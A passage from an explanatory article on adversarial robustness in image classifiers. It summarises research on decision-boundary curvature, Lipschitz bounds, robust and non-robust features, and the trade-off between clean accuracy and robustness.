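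The robust network's boundaries are flatter partly because they are farther from the image. At its nearest point, a boundary can't curve around the image more tightly than a circle centred on the image, or another part of it would be closer. A boundary 0.1 away can therefore have a curvature around the image of at most 10, and one 0.8 away at most 1.25. This limit doesn't apply to boundaries that bend away from the image. The standard network's boundaries bent away on average, so distance alone doesn't explain why the robust network's were flatter.

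Training method mattered more than architecture or clean accuracy. Boundaries were somewhat farther away in the robust WideResNet-70 than in the robust ResNet-50, but this gap was small compared with the one between standard and robust networks. The curvature results also held for the WideResNet-70 in a smaller check with ten images. Both architectures are residual networks, though, so very different designs could still behave differently. Paiton and colleagues also used only one training run for each CIFAR-10 network.

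They also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is known to be 1/r. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by 150 on average, while their own was accurate to about 15 decimal places. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues was off by 0.1, the error that one extra zero among ten curvatures would produce. Its error would be negligible for images, which have far more dimensions.

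### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class lay across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They calculated the entropy of these classes, which is 0 if every direction leads to the same class and grows as the classes become more numerous and more evenly represented. One might expect adversarial training to lower this entropy, because if meaningless perturbations no longer change the network's prediction, the nearest wrong classes should be ones that look similar to the right class, as dogs do to cats.

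After adversarial training, entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50. It rose from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats and from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, but fell for birds (1.72 to 1.59) and ships (1.74 to 1.39). Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training weakens the link between how close a class is to an image and how similar it is in meaning. This may be because training moves the nearest boundaries back the most, which would leave them about as far away as the boundaries with unrelated classes.

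This result is less certain than the results on distance and curvature. In the WideResNet-70, entropy rose for only six classes, and for cats it fell from 1.53 to 1.41. The perturbations also seemed to become more meaningful. When the robust ResNet-50 misclassified altered ships as cars, the alterations included shapes like wheels.

### Does flatness make a network robust?

These measurements show that flat boundaries and robustness occur together. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found evidence that flatness is at least part of the cause of robustness. They started from a standard ResNet-18 and added a curvature penalty, which penalised the change in the loss gradient between each image and a point a short step away, in roughly the direction an attacker would choose. This gave the network much of the robustness of adversarial training.

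The penalty also worked in other experiments. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained with it reached 41.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the penalty raised robust accuracy under a budget of 12 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. Robustness increased steadily as curvature fell. An attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD on the WideResNet, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain its robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap to adversarial training comes either from effects that a second-order approximation misses or from poorly chosen settings.

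A flat boundary isn't enough to make a classifier robust, though. The linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s had one, but it was easy to attack because the boundary was too close to the digits.

Low steepness isn't enough either. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched near each test image for the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size. The average of these ratios estimates the local Lipschitz constant, meaning the Lipschitz constant within a small region. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output under attack.

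| Training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |

Adversarial training made the network about 16 times smoother near the test images. A gradient penalty made it almost as smooth but only half as robust. A smooth network can still be fragile if it scores the correct class only slightly above another class. In the extreme case, a constant function is as smooth as possible but useless as a classifier (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*).

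Too little curvature in a network can also reduce its robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation functions curve in adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative of the activation function was between 4 and 10, and lower on either side. They attribute the drop below 4 to networks that were not expressive enough. Activation functions can curve sharply even if the network's decision boundary is nearly flat near the data.

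### Enforcing a Lipschitz bound

Another approach is to use the weights to bound the network's steepness everywhere. Each layer of a simple ReLU network can amplify a change by at most the norm of its weight matrix, so the product of the norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 4, the network can amplify an input change at most 24-fold.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept this product small by shrinking the largest singular values of every weight matrix after each update. They compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both had about 45% clean accuracy. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with ordinary weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grew.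 Its probability for the correct class was lower on clean images but fell more gradually.

Neither network was trained adversarially, so the comparison supports a link between smoothness and robustness that doesn't depend on training on attacks. The two networks also used different optimisers, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the bound. A bound 500 times lower doesn't mean the network is 500 times as robust, because dividing all the scores by 500 would lower the bound just as much without changing any prediction. The lower probabilities suggest that smaller scores account for some of the difference. An accuracy of 45% is also less than half that of a good CIFAR-10 network.

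Low bounds on steepness reduced accuracy in larger models. Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with 145 million parameters to predict the next piece of text. With a bound of 10, the model was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained one. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A bound that large is almost useless for estimating the model's actual steepness, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer. On a sample of text, the largest activation in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

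### Smooth near the data, but not everywhere

Yang and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants, while Newhouse and colleagues bounded the global constant, which covers every possible input. Robustness requires only local smoothness. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small enough local constant around a correctly classified image rules out nearby adversarial examples, regardless of what the function does elsewhere.

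Adversarial training encourages a small local Lipschitz constant but doesn't guarantee a small global one. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, proved that if the classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart, a network can classify every example correctly under attack and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. The steep parts can lie in regions that contain no data. Adversarially trained networks do seem to have some of this global steepness. Across four architectures and three forms of adversarial training, Liang and Huang found layer norms at least as large as those of standard networks. Large norms don't prove that a network is steep, since one layer can cancel what another amplifies, but they do mean that the product of the norms doesn't indicate how robust the network is.

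Adversarial training can even raise the global upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracked this bound while networks trained on the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest examples. It grew much faster with the hard examples. To fit those examples under attack, a network has to change its output a lot over a short distance.

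Penalising the layer norms directly did little for robustness in Liang and Huang's experiments. Under budgets of 4 and 8, networks trained with these penalties had almost no robust accuracy. Under a budget of 1, the effect on a ResNet-18 ranged from a gain of six points to a loss of 17, with the largest loss under one of the strongest penalties. Newhouse and colleagues' better result probably reflects a much tighter constraint. A mild penalty lowers the norms, but the network can still be steep around the images.

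Tightly limiting a network's sensitivity can still leave it vulnerable to attack. Liang and Huang tested a published network in which no layer could increase the l2 length of a change to its input. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.4% under the usual l-infinity budget of 8 out of 255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks. Part of the gap arises because the network's constraint used the l2 norm while the attack budget used the l-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8 produces a change with an l2 length of 1.7 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, over three times the l2 budget in Paiton and colleagues' experiment.

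The main advantage of a global Lipschitz bound is that it can prove robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the others gives a distance within which no attack can succeed. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that ordinary networks have global bounds far too large for such proofs, but that training a network to have a small global constant may make its steepness more uniform, so that its local and global constants become similar.

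Proofs based on local constants are harder to obtain because they require a separate bound on the network's steepness around each image. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed such bounds around 20 handwritten digits, for a standard network and one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, and the bounds tracked how often attacks succeeded. Khan and colleagues used a less computationally demanding method, which adds random noise to the training images and penalises the network wherever its output changes too much. On handwritten digits, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.2, while unconstrained models failed almost completely. They describe this robustness as empirical and not certified, since random noise can easily miss the steepest direction.

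## Which features does a robust model stop using?

A network's output can stay nearly constant around its training images only if the network ignores the properties that a small perturbation can change. Some of those properties predict the label, so adversarial training makes a network stop using information that would help it classify clean images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that standard networks are easy to attack because they use this information. On this view, an adversarial example works by altering patterns that predict the class but that people can't see.

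### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues count as a feature any function f that turns an input into a number. How furry an animal looks could be one, and so could a faint texture that nobody would notice. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with each feature rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the definitions are:

- A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ above 0, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ.
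- It is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ above 0, if the average of the smallest value of y·f(x + δ) within the budget is at least γ.
- It is a **useful, non-robust feature** if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but the worst-case average is negative.

The weak inputs in the earlier linear example are useful, non-robust features, because a perturbation within an l-infinity budget of 0.1 can change their typical value from 0.05 to −0.05. The same budget could reduce an input with a typical value of 1 only to 0.9, so that input is robust. The weak inputs would also be robust under a budget of 0.04.

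Adversarial training usually reduces a feature's weight gradually instead of switching it off. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means. The best ordinary classifier gives each independent feature a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance. Training against a small l2 budget leaves the means alone but replaces each variance s with

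**s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)**

where 1/λ grows with the budget. Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. They predict the label equally well, because both means are one standard deviation from zero. Ordinary training gives them weights of 1 and 10. If 1/λ is 0.1, adversarial training gives them weights of 0.84 and 0.73. The strong feature loses 16% of its weight and the faint one loses 93%.

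### Images rebuilt from a robust model

Nobody can list the features in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues let trained networks select them. Their first experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an l2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image, for example of a ship, and record the network's representation of it, meaning the values in the last layer before the class scores.
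3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels, over 1,000 gradient steps, until the network's representation of it is close to that of the ship.
4. Label the result "ship", and repeat the process for every training image.

Anything left over from the random starting image is unrelated to the label, so ideally only the features the robust network uses still predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. For comparison, they also rebuilt the images using a standard network.

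| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third network never trained on an attack, yet it resisted almost half of the attacks with a budget of 0.25. Ordinary training produced this partly robust network when only the data changed, so the vulnerability doesn't come only from the training method or the architecture. The training images for the last row mostly looked like the random images they were made from, so their labels seemed wrong, but a network trained on them still learned to classify clean photographs.

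### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for each training image and used PGD to find a perturbation, with l2 norm at most 0.5, that made a standard network predict that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

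In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the CIFAR-10 list, so horses were labeled "ship" and ships were labeled "truck". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on clean images with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with fixed targets, compared with 10% for random guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

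The networks learned to recognise real images of the target classes because the perturbations contained real information about those classes. For example, a photograph of a horse that has been altered and relabelled "ship" still looks like a horse, but the perturbation has added faint patterns that the first network associates with ships. If those patterns also occur in real photographs of ships, a new network that learns to associate them with the label "ship" will recognise real ships.

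The fixed-target version is the harder test because the visible shapes are misleading. In that training set, images with ship shapes are always labeled "truck", while images with faint ship patterns are labeled "ship". A clean photograph of a ship contains both, so a network that relied on shape would call it a truck. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network often relied on the faint patterns instead of the shapes.

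With random targets, some of the accuracy comes from robust features. An attack can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and a network can learn from that small shift if the labels are otherwise unrelated to the shapes. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with ten linear features that were provably robust. A classifier using only those features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-target images and 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target images. The fixed-target result is therefore the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

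Another objection is that the perturbations may be unnecessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that this experiment and the one with perturbed images are both forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, including its mistakes. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this kind of distillation works only if the first network's mistakes reflect features that are useful on real images. That seems right, since some adversarial examples fool the first network just as well, but a second network trained on them learns nothing useful.

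The feature account also helps explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples often fool several networks, because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

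### How gradient descent chooses between features

Why would training prefer faint patterns when robust features are available? Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved an answer for a simplified type of image made up of patches. Each class has one robust feature and one non-robust feature, and each patch contains one of the two plus random noise. Li and Li make three main assumptions:

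- Robust features are strong but sparse, like a cat's ears, which take up only a few patches.
- Non-robust features are weak but dense, like a faint texture across most of the picture. There are so many of them that the sum of their strengths, each raised to some power of at least 3, is much larger than the same sum for the robust features.
- The budget roughly equals the strength of a non-robust feature. An attacker can replace that feature with the one for another class, but can only weaken a robust feature.

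A network could reach almost zero loss on clean images by using only the robust features or only the non-robust ones. Since the clean loss is nearly the same either way, which features it ends up using depends on which ones gradient descent learns first.

Let A and B measure how strongly a two-layer network has learned a class's robust and non-robust features, respectively. For small inputs, the network's units respond in proportion to the cube of the input. Early in ordinary training, each step therefore increases A in proportion to A² times the sum of the cubed strengths of the robust patches. B grows by the same rule, using the strengths of the non-robust patches instead.

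In Li and Li's simulation, each image had one robust patch with a strength of 2 and fifteen non-robust patches with a strength of 1. The sums of cubes are 8 and 15, so B grows faster even though each non-robust patch is half as strong. Because the growth rule squares A and B, a small lead widens quickly. If A and B start out equal and follow this rule exactly, A has only about doubled by the time B shoots up. The network then classifies its training images correctly and the loss drops to almost zero, so A grows little after that.

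Adversarial training starts in the same way. Li and Li's attack takes a single step in proportion to the gradient, up to the budget, so it does little while the weights are small. Once B is large, the attack can cancel the non-robust feature completely. Learning that feature more strongly then no longer reduces the loss, so B stops growing. The attack only weakens the robust feature. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, a patch with a strength of 2 keeps 0.8, or 40%. The cube of 40% is about 6%, so A grows at about 6% of its normal rate, but it keeps growing and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, the network first reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. Robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 passes through the data.

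Li and Li proved that, when the data has enough dimensions, ordinary training produces a network that makes almost no errors on clean test images but misclassifies almost all attacked ones. Adversarial training acts as a prior in this setting, producing a network that makes almost no errors on either.

The proof covers only a two-layer network and a single-step attack, and training deeper networks with such an attack can cause catastrophic overfitting. In the proof's model, robust features alone are enough for nearly perfect accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually somewhat reduces the clean accuracy of real networks.

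Li and Li also tracked feature learning in deeper networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using images rebuilt with Ilyas and colleagues' first method. With ordinary training, the networks mostly learned the non-robust features, and adversarial training shifted learning towards the robust ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had defined the non-robust features as whatever a standard network used. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) avoids this problem by using toy networks whose features are known in advance. In these networks too, adversarial training dropped the non-robust features.

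### Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

Some perturbations fool a network without changing anything that predicts the label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found them by modifying the PGD attack. Each step pushed the attacked network towards a wrong class while pushing ten other networks of the same design towards the correct class. A pattern that all the networks had learned would also fool the other ten, so the attack had to use weaknesses specific to its target.

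Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

A new network trained on images from the second attack learned to associate the visible shapes with their shifted labels, and it assigned 75.9% of clean images to the next class in the list. It learned nothing useful about the true classes from these images.

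Nakkiran also built a dataset with no obvious non-robust features. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, it failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, because memorising the wrong labels had made its output change steeply between very similar images.

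The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also open to criticism. Nakkiran pointed out that for any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same outputs on every real image but different outputs on images very close to them. The definition counts that function as a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset has some. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged a related gap in their definition, but they argued that their experiments show something stronger, because a new network could not learn to classify clean images from such artificial features.

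In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs. They claimed that removing the bugs would not be enough to make a network robust, because the useful non-robust features would remain.

### Counting the bugs

How common each kind of adversarial example is depends on the size of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that doesn't work by adding or removing features of the data. To detect bugs, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. They measured how much a perturbation changed this average, then divided that change by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the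 difference between two sets of probabilities.

A score of 1 means that the altered image differs from the original, as measured by the other copies, as much as a real image of the new class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a weakness of one particular network. Perturbations that score below 0.1 count as bugs, and the table gives their share of the successful PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Budgets are measured in the l-infinity norm, and the robust network was trained with a budget of 8.

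| Network | Attack budget | Robust accuracy | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| Robust | 8 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Robust | 16 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Robust | 32 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Small attacks on the standard network mostly exploited bugs, and larger ones mostly changed features. The robust network showed the same pattern at larger budgets. Even its features are vulnerable to large enough attacks. At a budget of 32, nearly every attack succeeded, almost always by changing features.

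These shares depend on the attack as well as the network. PGD found almost no bugs in the standard network at a budget of 8, but Nakkiran's attack, which was designed to find them, succeeded 98.6% of the time against a similar network at the same budget. The standard network still has bugs, but PGD tends to change features once the budget is large enough. The measure also assumes that copies of a network share its features but not its bugs. If all the copies had the same flaw, the measure would count it as a feature.

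Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protects against both bugs and fragile features. They estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the features a network uses. On average, this was about 3 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for the standard network and 13 for the robust one. They compared adversarial training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network against small worst-case changes to its weights instead of its inputs. At an attack budget of 1, that method reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it didn't change the size of perturbation needed to alter features, so a network can lose many of its bugs and still rely on the same fragile features.

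The measure also helps to explain why training on the rebuilt images gave less robustness than adversarial training. In Crawford and colleagues' version of that experiment, a network trained on images rebuilt from a robust network had 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8, compared with 61.6% for the robust network itself. Bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks. Most of the attacks changed features, using perturbations about as small as those that work on a standard network. When Crawford and colleagues used the new network to rebuild the images again, the results looked like those from a standard network.

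They conclude that robust features can contain simpler non-robust ones, so ordinary training on the rebuilt images can still teach the network fragile patterns. Filtering the data makes these patterns somewhat less useful to the network, but adversarial training directly penalises the network for relying on them.

### Features that help only with labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used three training methods that work without labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. Li and colleagues applied each method to CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from either a robust or a standard network,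 then trained a linear classifier on the resulting representations. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

This ratio was at least 0.79 for every method when the images were rebuilt from a robust network. When they were rebuilt from a standard network, ordinary supervised training still worked well, but the ratio fell to 0.43 for contrastive learning and 0.31 for the worst method. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

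Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method rather than "real" features. Their results narrow the claim but don't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition requires only that a feature predict the label. A faint pattern can help separate ships from trucks without helping a network fill in a missing part of a ship. Non-robust features taken from the label-free methods didn't transfer well either, so each method seems to have its own.

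### Medical images and distribution shift

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five medical tasks, whose images included tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound. They used an l-infinity budget of 4 and altered only the training images that the standard network had classified correctly. For comparison, they trained a robust network with TRADES.

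The networks trained on relabelled images did better than chance on all five tasks. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was 59.2% for classifying tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.6% for detecting pneumonia, compared with 50%. Because the targets were random, some of the accuracy above chance may come from the leakage that Goh measured.

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images with artificial changes such as blur, noise, compression and altered contrast. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the tasks.

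| Task | Network | Original test images | Changed test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

In four of the five tasks, the standard networks did better on images like those they had trained on, and the robust ones did better when the images were changed. The exception was pneumonia, where even the network trained only on relabelled images did well on the changed ones. A hospital that always uses the same scanner might therefore prefer a standard network, while one that receives images from many sources might prefer a robust one. However, the changes were artificial, and some, such as noise, resemble the perturbations used in adversarial training. Mouton and colleagues didn't test images from other hospitals, or standard networks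 trained to cope with blur and noise. Such training might narrow the gap.

Non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

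## Why does robustness lower accuracy on clean data?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with a residual network that reached 92.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training with l-infinity budgets of 2, 4 and 8, its clean accuracy was 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. At a budget of 8, using clean examples for half of each training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

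Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, training with a budget of 0.1 didn't reduce it. When Tsipras and colleagues used only a small part of the training data, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on digits. They suggest that it then works like data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of images to a small training set. As the training set grew, the benefit disappeared and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy instead.

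Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate a standard model would have been. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up this figure for models on the RobustBench ranking. The table covers the 90 models whose exact architecture had a published accuracy under standard training. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Average difference in clean accuracy |
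|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8 | 10 | −14.0 points |

Only one of the 90 robust models beat its standard counterpart, by 0.4 points. The differences are approximate, because the standard models came from other people's training runs and some of the robust models had extra training data.

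### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the loss can be unavoidable. Their proof uses an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong input and d weak ones:

- The strong input equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak input follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small number such as 3/√d.

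Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak inputs, so η is 0.03. The strong input alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak input has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when it misses its mean by more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is therefore right 99.9% of the time.

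If an attacker can change every input by up to 2η, or 0.06, it can shift each weak input's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak inputs then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong input, which is always 1 or −1. The weak inputs are therefore useful but non-robust features, and a classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

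No classifier can escape this conflict by combining the inputs more cleverly. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

**robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)**

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy, which a classifier using only the strong input achieves.

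The limit follows from the examples in which the strong input disagrees with the weak ones. Suppose the strong input is −1 but the weak ones point to +1. On clean data, this is a +1 example whose strong input is wrong, and such disagreements make up 5% of all examples. Under attack, the same combination is usually a −1 example whose strong input is right, and disagreements make up 95% of examples. Because the attack gives the weak inputs exactly the distribution of the other class, a classifier can't distinguish the two cases, and any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of clean examples, which is a fifth of the disagreements. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked disagreements, or 19% of all attacked examples.

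More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a linear classifier and weak inputs that are slightly stronger, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak inputs no weight and reaches accuracy p on both clean and adversarial data. They saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The robust version gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the budget.

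### Real classes look far apart

Yang and colleagues argued that this conflict doesn't arise with photographs. An attacker who alters two images can make them identical only if the distance between them is at most twice the attack budget. For each image in four collections, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image from a different class. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each collection, measured in the l-infinity norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

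| Images | Twice the usual budget | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. Such a perturbation leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the prediction stays the same. The function is also smooth, since the distance to a class can't change faster than the input moves. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27 on the 0-to-255 scale, more than three times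 the usual perturbation limit of 8.

Ordinary architectures can represent a function that is both accurate and robust, at least on a fixed set of images. Yang and colleagues trained a wide network on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This rules out a lack of capacity as the reason for low test scores, but the network didn't have to generalise, because it was trained on the same images it was tested on.

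### How both results can hold

The two theorems apply to different kinds of data. The classes overlap in Tsipras and colleagues' task because a normal distribution has no outer limit, so any set of weak inputs could come from either class. The nearest-class theorem requires a gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues conclude from their measurements that real images have this gap, so the trade-off is not inherent to image classification.

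The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because examples from the artificial task would also be far apart, yet no classifier for that task is both very accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak inputs, two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 on at least one input, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs of examples are far apart whether or not their classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, while their theorem concerns the whole distribution. Human vision is perhaps a better reason to think that robust and accurate rules exist, but Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

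Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network still has to learn it from a limited number of examples. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, a gap of 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 points for the standard network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. It could fit its training data, so most of its errors on test images came from poor generalisation.

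Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of the loss. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The best standard network's clean accuracy was still higher, at 96.7%. Since dropout improved both measures, the original network was not yet at any unavoidable limit.

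### Robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that some tasks require only one labelled example for high clean accuracy but many for robustness. In their main task, the two classes have opposite means, θ and −θ, and each example is its class mean plus random noise. The learner has to estimate θ.

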